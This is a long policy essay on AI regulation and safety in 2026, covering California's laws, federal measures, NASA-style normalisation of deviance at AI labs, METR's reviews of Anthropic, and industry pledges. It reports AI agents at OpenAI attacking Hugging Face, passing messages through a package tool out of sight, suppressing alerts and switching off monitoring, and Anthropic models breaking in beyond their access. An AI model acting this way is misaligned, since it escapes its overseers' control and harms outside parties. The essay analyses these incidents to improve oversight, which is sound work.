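In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California for a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and testing, to catch behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential data. OpenAI may have changed its mind about the danger, but the request also suited its interests. It had already accepted slower research for tighter controls, and a law would place similar burdens on its rivals. As in the two-company game, each developer could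 be better off if all had to be careful.

Other industry leaders soon made it politically safer for Newsom to act. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in frontier AI development, with support from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Newsom signed an executive order on AI less than a week later, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

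In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated 18 September, Newsom gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The agencies had to consider outside evaluators based inside developers' laboratories, a kill switch and a wider definition of reportable incidents. The bill Newsom vetoed had included audits and a kill switch. In the order, he mentions the recent hacks and the industry's own calls for regulation, and blames the lack of federal action on "a failure of leadership by the President and Congressional leaders".

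The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November and went much further than OpenAI's request. Newsom's office summarised it in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing at every stage from training to release. It could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency, and could also cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

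None of these recommendations is law yet. Legislators return on 7 December, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The timing fits Peltzman's account of sudden change and the theory of blame. Once inaction had become harder to defend, Newsom revived ideas he had rejected, and criticised Washington as he did so. He also had a national audience in mind, since CalMatters describes him as a likely presidential candidate in 2028. But the incidents, the industry's change of position and Newsom's ambitions would all have favoured action, so one state's history cannot show how much each mattered.

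It is more surprising that Newsom's proposals responded to the incidents with prevention rather than relief, but this makes sense if voters reward prevention they can see. Wiblin, who advocates the proposals, reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that about three-quarters of Californians wanted the government to require safety tests for advanced AI even before the incidents. The report also recommends continuous oversight, which is closer to a police patrol than a fire alarm. Legislators may find it easier to accept because independent evaluators would do most of the monitoring. Industry may regain influence when legislators settle details such as the 48-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which CalMatters describes in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

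### Washington

Federal officials have relied more on informal power. An executive order of June 2026 disclaimed any licensing requirement and created a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

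This happened before the attack on Hugging Face, so governments don't always wait for a public incident. The executive branch could act quickly because it already had export controls and didn't need a vote in Congress. But an informal system lets officials use their discretion without a published standard that others can hold them to. They can take credit for stopping a model, or call the framework voluntary if they let a dangerous one through. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. CalMatters reported that President Donald Trump still publicly favoured faster AI development and described calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy".

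The November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the news outlet Transformer judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that groups favouring safety had done well. These results are a problem for any simple version of Olson's argument. The public may be too large to organise, but a campaign group with only a few committed backers can speak for the public. An industry that organises well can also still lose.

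By early December, members of Congress had proposed three major AI bills, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to outsiders. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

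All three bills need either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and Wiblin reports that they don't yet have those votes. In California, the governor and legislature broadly agree, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, so the same incidents made legislation much easier to pass in Sacramento than in Washington. Legislators in a divided system can also win credit for proposing a strong bill that they don't expect to become law, so the number of bills is a poor measure of political commitment.

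### When delay is reasonable

Officials also act on conviction and evidence. Wiener wrote SB 1047 two years before the incidents, against the wishes of powerful companies in his own district. Newsom may have changed his position for a good reason, since dangers that were hypothetical in 2024 were well documented by September 2026.

In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues describe an *evidence dilemma*. AI changes so quickly that an early law may entrench rules that don't work, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm. They expect the evidence gathered under SB 53 to ease the dilemma for later laws. One of them has since moved to Anthropic and another to California's Office of Emergency Services, both of which have a stake in those laws. These moves show how much AI companies and government draw on the same small group of experts, though they don't make the argument wrong.

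Whether officials should wait depends on what they would learn and what could happen in the meantime. Suppose a rule would cost society 30 and prevent a loss of 100, with a 50% chance that the danger is real. If a year's wait would settle the question, the state would need the rule only half the time, at an average cost of 15. If a real danger had a 10% chance of striking during that year, waiting would add an expected loss of 5, for a total of 20, which is less than the 30 it would cost to act now. At a 40% chance, the total would be 35, and acting now would be better. If the year brought no useful evidence and the state then passed the rule anyway, waiting would cost 35 even at the 10% chance.

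The 2024 veto is easier to defend on these terms than the 2025 reporting threshold, because a state that waits for evidence needs to collect it, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The state also left independent evaluation out of the law, although the experts' draft had suggested it. Newsom's September 2026 order asked for a wider definition of reportable incidents, which would let the state learn from events like the Hugging Face attack without depending on the victim to reveal them.

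## Finding the risks an organisation is built to overlook

A law that requires developers to report incidents can only reveal what someone inside the company has noticed and passed on. Several OpenAI employees saw signs of trouble weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody connected them. Accident researchers have studied this kind of failure most closely at NASA, which lost two space shuttles 17 years apart in much the same way.

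### How the *Challenger* engineers came to accept the damage

The shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint, but cold rubber springs back slowly into a gap.

NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had seen trouble with the seals for years. By design, hot gas was never supposed to reach them. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas burned away part of one of the rubber rings that formed the seals. Engineers calculated that a ring could lose much more rubber and still hold, so they judged the risk acceptable, and the next flight came back safely. Later flights returned with soot behind the main ring, and in 1985 gas burned through a main ring and damaged the backup. NASA's booster manager,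 Lawrence Mulloy, then imposed a formal restriction on launches, which he waived for every flight that followed.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). A group notices a departure from what it expected, finds a reason to accept it and sees no harm follow. It then judges the next departure against the one it has already accepted. Vaughan found that NASA's staff had mostly followed the rules, including the rules for granting exceptions, which made the drift hard for them to see.

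On the night before the launch, with freezing weather on the way, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the seals were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Mulloy asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers conferred privately, and one told the head of engineering to put on his management hat. They then approved the launch over their engineers' objections. Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, later testified that they had been asked to prove the launch unsafe, when the usual practice was to prove it safe.

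The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan disagreed, and found no sign that anyone had knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule. The disagreement matters when designing penalties, because a fine may deter a manager who knowingly takes a risk to please a customer, but not one who sees no unusual risk. On Vaughan's account, incentives had most of their effect earlier, when tight budgets and schedules made it normal to keep flying while engineers studied the seals.

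### Why the warning doesn't reach the top

Normalisation affects the people closest to a problem, but others may never hear of the problem because people tone down bad news as they pass it up. NASA reviewed each launch at four levels, and each level gave the next a shorter account. Doubts are easy to cut from a summary because they invite questions that the presenter can't answer. The senior officials who approved the *Challenger* launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers had opposed it. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Even if each of four levels passes on 70% of warnings, only 24% reach the top.

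The division of labour also hides problems unintentionally. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through Artifactory, a tool meant only for fetching software packages, and in early July they used it so heavily that it failed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know about the agents' messages, so they treated Artifactory as a broken service and had it rebuilt.

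Fear of lawsuits can discourage employees from keeping written records. In 2014 the lawyer Anton Valukas investigated why General Motors had taken more than a decade to recall cars with an ignition switch that could cut power to the airbags. He found that some employees had taken no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. A liability rule can therefore make a company more careful but also make its problems harder to find. To counter this, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim, which would give the company a financial reason to keep records.

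### *Columbia* and the return of the pattern

On 16 January 2003, insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch and hit its left wing. The shuttle broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven crew members. NASA's design did not allow for foam to come off, but the accident investigation board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Managers had come to regard the foam loss as a maintenance problem.

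While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email recalling NASA's own posters telling staff to say so if something was not safe. He never sent it because he did not want to bypass his superiors. A slide prepared for managers had a reassuring title about test data, but a line near the bottom showed that the foam that had hit the wing was 640 times larger than the pieces used in those tests.

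The board concluded that NASA had not fixed the institutional causes of the *Challenger* accident. NASA's staff knew the story well, and some had lived through it. The agency had set up a new safety office at its headquarters, but safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. NASA gave managers a screensaver that counted down to the 19 February 2004 deadline for a space station component. The shuttle had flown 87 times since *Challenger* without losing a crew, and each safe return made the foam look less dangerous.

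David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in 2026, argues that the underlying problem at AI companies is their culture rather than particular rules. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees that determined people can get round any rule. NASA's history supports them up to a point, since formal reviews did not prevent the loss of either shuttle. But a culture of caution also has to survive budgets and deadlines that reward something else, and NASA failed to sustain one even after seven people died in the first accident.

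### Tracing the signals

A regulator, auditor or board member can look for the same pattern before an accident. The procedure below draws on the NASA cases and on the idea of mapping incentives one decision at a time, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **List the warning signals.** Ask what staff would see if a safeguard were failing, such as an internet connection from a sealed test or a score that is too good. Include waivers, repeated exceptions and alerts that staff closed without action, because these record what the organisation has learned to accept.
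2. **Trace who receives each one.** Take real examples and follow them from the person who first noticed to the most senior person who heard. Put the different versions side by side to see what dropped out.
3. **Ask what it costs that person to pass it on.** Find out what happened to the last person whose warning came to nothing, and whether staff must prove danger before work stops.
4. **Look for signals that nobody is paid to collect.** For each way the system could fail, ask whose job includes looking for it and whose budget covers the work.

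An invented example shows why the third step matters. An engineer thinks there is a 2% chance that an odd log entry is serious. Reporting it would annoy colleagues, which the engineer counts as a loss of 1, and would earn credit worth 20 if the engineer turned out to be right. The expected credit is only 0.4, so the engineer keeps quiet. If a serious problem would mean a loss of 1,000 for the company, the warning is worth 20 to the company. The company could change the engineer's decision by raising the credit above 50 or by reducing the engineer's loss from reporting to below 0.4. Reducing the loss may be easier, for example if staff can report a doubt without stopping anyone's work.

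OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident is detailed enough to try the procedure on. The entries in the third column are inferences from what each group would have had to interrupt or pay for.

| Signal | Who received it | Likely cost of acting | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchanging messages, late May | An internal team | Interrupting training | The team did not tell senior staff |
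| Alert about suspicious activity, 27 June | Staff on call | Stopping colleagues' test | The test continued |
| Artifactory outage, early July | Leaders responsible for the service | A longer investigation | They had the service rebuilt without learning about the messages |
| Behaviour that researchers wanted to monitor | Nobody | Staff and computing time | OpenAI did not collect it |

Accounts differ on how OpenAI responded to the early signs. Engadget reports that OpenAI blocked the agents' access after noticing it in May. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, stresses that a team saw the board several times and chose not to interfere or tell anyone more senior. Both accounts may be true of different moments, and in either case the agents found new routes. OpenAI has since accepted that the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response",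 according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

The last row is the most serious, because even the best reporting line can't pass on information that nobody gathers. NPR reported that, after the attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Mowshowitz reads the company's report as saying that the safeguards on its public products would have caught the attack. The difference in safeguards follows the incentives, since a failure in a public product reaches paying customers, while a failure in an internal test had done OpenAI very little harm until July. The company now plans to use more computing power to monitor its models' written reasoning.

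California says that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company has disclosed publicly. If most of these episodes did no harm, they could have led staff to treat a loss of control as routine, though the number alone isn't enough to tell whether they did.

At an AI company, unlike at NASA, the system being monitored can also interfere with the warning. According to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company reported in October that agents working inside it could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). A reviewer tracing a warning at an AI company therefore has to ask whether the model could block it.

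### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes long assessments of its own risks, so outsiders can examine its reasoning as well as what went wrong. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

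In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher.

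A company's "low" risk rating is much weaker evidence if its methods often miss high risks. Suppose a reader is at first 80% sure that the risk is low, and that the company's methods rate it "low" 95% of the time when it is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A "low" rating then raises the reader's confidence only to about 86%. If the methods missed a high risk 5% of the time, the same rating would raise it to nearly 99%.

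METR's reviewers read the internal version of the report, and some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to omit these examples, since describing gaps in monitoring could help an attacker. But the public got a more reassuring account than the reviewers did, much as NASA's senior officials got a more reassuring account than its engineers did. The review was also limited, because it relied on the internal report alone and Anthropic could have vetoed it, although the company removed nothing.

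METR has reached mixed verdicts of this kind more than once. In May, METR (2026) accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's previous report on the risks of automating AI research but found the evidence for it inadequate. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The history of the O-rings is a reason to be wary of this repetition. Each half-year that passes without incident makes the "low" rating feel better established, but METR accepted the August rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and that reason gets weaker with every new model.

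Anthropic also had signals that nobody was responsible for. The blog post on the August report describes a gap in the company's classifiers, the automated filters for dangerous content, that went unnoticed for eleven months. People who get past a filter don't complain that it failed, so somebody has to be paid to test it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights another disclosure, that unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources while nobody monitored them.

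These admissions are public because Anthropic made them, and a reviewer who only counts admitted failures will rank the frankest company as the worst. But Anthropic has not been equally frank throughout. It told Congress in a letter that the break-ins by its models were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later retreated from that position. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei has since agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

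### The problem of hindsight

Warnings look more obvious after an accident than they did before it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out think that outcome was more likely, and change their minds about which earlier facts were relevant. NASA had granted 3,233 waivers for critical shuttle components by the time of the *Columbia* accident, and almost all of them did no harm. A reviewer who objected to every waiver would have been wrong nearly every time and would have kept the shuttle from flying.

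Anthropic's search of its own records shows how common false alarms can be. The first stage of the widened search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A second scan of those transcripts, by Claude, found no serious break-ins except the four that the company already knew about. With only one serious incident for every 2.3 million flags, staff who treated each flag as an emergency would soon stop reading them.

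The procedure therefore has to include cases that ended well. A reviewer can draw a sample of past warnings, most of them harmless, and have someone remove the outcomes before judging how staff handled each warning. The sample also gives a rough idea of how useful a signal is. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 test runs would end in an accident if nobody stopped them, and an alert goes off in 9 of those and in 5% of the rest. The company would get about 509 alerts, or about 57 for each accident it could prevent. Stopping every time is worthwhile only if an accident costs more than 57 times as much as a stop. If it costs less, the company needs a cheaper response, such as having a second person check the log.

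An organisation can also miss a danger by studying only the cases where something went wrong. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, the engineers compared flights with damaged seals and found damage at both low and high temperatures, so the cold did not seem decisive. They had left out the flights without damage. The commission later included them and found damage on all four launches below 66°F (19°C), but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data, but the engineers had the records they needed to see the pattern before the launch.

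Hindsight is less of a problem when the reviewer judges how the organisation passed on a warning instead of whether the warning proved correct. The staff on call on 27 June may have made a reasonable decision with the information they had. A reviewer would ask whether anyone had told them what another team saw in May, even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face.

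## Estimating what moral pressure can achieve

Once someone has found a risk that a company overlooks, the easiest remedy is to ask the company to deal with it. Moral pressure needs no legislation and can start the same day. AI developers came under a great deal of it in 2026, much of it from their own staff and even their chief executives. An analyst can estimate whether it will be enough by comparing what a company would lose by giving way with what it would lose by refusing, and can check afterwards whether the company did anything it would not have done anyway.

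### Why sincere agreement may change nothing

A company that slows down alone bears the whole loss but gets only part of the benefit, because a safer industry also benefits its rivals and everyone else. In the two-company game, a company is 29 better off going fast, so bad publicity would have to hurt it by more than 29 to make it slow down.

Caring about other people may not close the gap. The careful choice also spares outsiders an expected loss of 49. A company that counted their losses at half the weight of its own would value this at 24.5, still less than 29. Slowing down helps outsiders even less if it gives the lead to a more reckless rival. If the rival's chance of an accident rose from 1% to 1.5%, half the benefit to outsiders would disappear, and even a company that counted their losses in full would go fast.

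The leaders of an AI company can therefore believe that the technology is dangerous, say so in public and keep developing it. Their reasoning may be sound, but it excuses any developer that thinks its rivals are worse.

### What happened to earlier pledges

The best evidence on industry pledges comes from the chemical industry. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to improve their environmental and safety practices. The programme had no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

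Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the figures on toxic releases that federal law had required plants to report since 1987, weighted each release by its toxicity, and adjusted for each plant's size and line of business. Their data covered about 1,500 companies up to 1996. Members improved more slowly than non-members.

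Companies chose whether to join, so the members may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their pollution. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used a statistical method to allow for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) and got a worse result: members' plants released 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants between 1988 and 2001. One possible explanation is that membership improved a company's reputation whether or not it reduced its pollution. Both studies cover years before the association required outside certification, so they are evidence about unverified promises. The studies were possible only because a law required both members and non-members to report their releases.

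Researchers who study AI pledges have no such data and must rely largely on what companies publish. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on topics such as testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company met each one. Two team members separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

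The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. The highest-scoring commitment, at 92%, was to mark AI-made audio and images so that people can trace their origin, but many companies met it only because they made no models that generate audio or images. All 16 companies described what their models could do, although Wang and colleagues point out that the market rewards this anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

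A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed anything, because the study did not compare signatories with companies that did not sign. A high score for published documents is a poor guide to how closely a company watches its own tests. OpenAI had the highest score, but its agents attacked Hugging Face 18 months after the scoring period ended.

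The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks, including the point at which they would stop developing a model. This promise was easier to check. Four more companies joined later. METR found 12 published policies to compare in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so 12 of the 20 companies had kept the promise to publish. That count doesn't show whether a company would stop when its policy required it.

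### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In September 2023, before Seoul, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need at each level of capability. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released a third version without that commitment (Anthropic, 2026).

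The company's explanation closely matches the arithmetic of the game. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its argument that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred flexible responses to being tied to the mast, but the purpose of a binding commitment is to remove a choice that will be tempting later. Anthropic could release itself from the pledge because nobody outside the company had the power to enforce it.

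The policy was still useful in other ways. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules for risk reports and their outside review, and METR reviewed one of those reports in October. GovAI also points out that such voluntary frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A promise can therefore influence the law even if the company later changes its mind.

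### The petition, the resignation and the call for a slowdown

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that more than 1,100 people initially signed it, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and a chief scientist at Meta. The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

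The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses that this was a request to prepare for a slowdown, and that people could sign without believing it was time to slow down. The modest request helps explain why so many people signed, but it also makes their signatures weak evidence of support for slowing down immediately.

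The signatories also threatened no action if the government or their employers ignored them. In 2023, by contrast, the OpenAI employees who threatened to quit got Sam Altman back as chief executive within days. Altman did not sign the 2026 petition, but he said in an interview published the same day that developers might have to slow down, and that they would have to do it without appearing to collude, according to AFP's *'AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare'* (2026). Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back a product, so even companies that all want to slow down may need the government's help.

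In early September, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He thought that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were locked in a race because they expected nobody else to act responsibly. He argued that no company could safely develop AI that surpassed humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown (The Straits Times, *'They're playing with our lives'*, 2026).

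Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. This time, two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly backed some of what Coxon had said (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). One, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The other, Samuel Marks, said that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors kept companies building AI.

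A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Coxon's resignation may have affected the timing, but Amodei had already signed the July petition. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two other reasons: the attack on Hugging Face and the speed at which AI was helping to build its successors. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier developer, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed itself only to the first of these proposals.

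AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with the call for a slowdown. Agreeing committed them to little, because supporting a slowdown for everyone does not oblige anyone to go first. Altman did promise similar outside evaluators at OpenAI. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back what they developed. Holding back products would protect the public from a dangerous release but not from a model that escapes during testing.

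Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected the idea and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's development.

On 29 September, Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all three, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. None of these measures limits how fast a company develops its models, although Amodei had called for such limits 17 days earlier.

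The accord creates no legal requirement. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. The companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures. To judge whether the accord has any effect, an observer would need to find something that a signatory started doing only after signing, such as appointing an auditor it did not have before.

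### What happened to the pace of development

Five weeks after the accord, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, one of the signatories, was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

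The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines scores from many tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave METR anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the speed-up.

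So Anthropic was accelerating while its chief executive called for a slowdown, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out. But the estimate is a poor test of whether the call had any effect, because most of the year it covers came before Amodei's essay, and METR's visit ended less than seven weeks after the essay. Nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have gone without the pressure.

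Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which may well be true.

Other signs of restraint are hard to find in the early autumn. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its best public model. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google had probably done most of the work on them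 before September, so the releases are weak evidence of what it changed afterwards.

The clearest concession came on 30 November, when Anthropic said it had delayed *pretraining* (the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data) for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on improving future ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that the delay had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

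These steps put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. They look smaller relative to the company's speed, because a company that works at twice its former pace and loses six weeks in a year would still make about 1.8 years' worth of its former progress. Amodei recommended that Congress require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, several times as long as the 14 days Anthropic adopted. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI began to improve itself in earnest, in which case the waits would total only 84 days.

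Anthropic could bear a 14-day wait alone, but asked for a law to impose a 60-day wait on everyone. The mechanism predicts roughly this gap.

### When pressure works

Moral pressure accompanied some changes in 2026. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August and resumed under tighter controls. Nolan describes the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic as partly a response to growing concern inside the industry. But OpenAI was also investigating a widely known attack, and state attorneys general were asking questions, so the changes can't be attributed to the petition alone.

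Publicity puts more pressure on a company when it rests on facts the company can't easily dispute. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) studied publicity of this kind from the US workplace-safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). From 2009, OSHA generally issued a press release when its fines against a workplace passed a cutoff of about $40,000. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff were otherwise much alike, so Johnson could compare what happened around each group almost as if OSHA had chosen at random which ones to publicise.

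After an OSHA press release about a fine, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. This is strong evidence that publicity can deter, but the employers had reason to fear fines as well as embarrassment. An inspector had established the facts, and employers who read the press release learned that OSHA was fining businesses like theirs. A critic of an AI developer usually has neither an inspector's findings nor the power to fine anyone. The Hugging Face attack was unusual because the victim had its own records and OpenAI then gave investigators some of the agents' transcripts.

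Johnson suggests that employers mainly wanted to avoid a costly reaction from their own workers. AI developers have a similar worry, because skilled researchers are scarce. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

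Amodei has an interest in telling this story, because it justifies his strategy of leading the industry by example. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that candidates may name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which could give its rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Staff pressure would be easier to measure if employees named a specific practice and said how many of them would leave without it.

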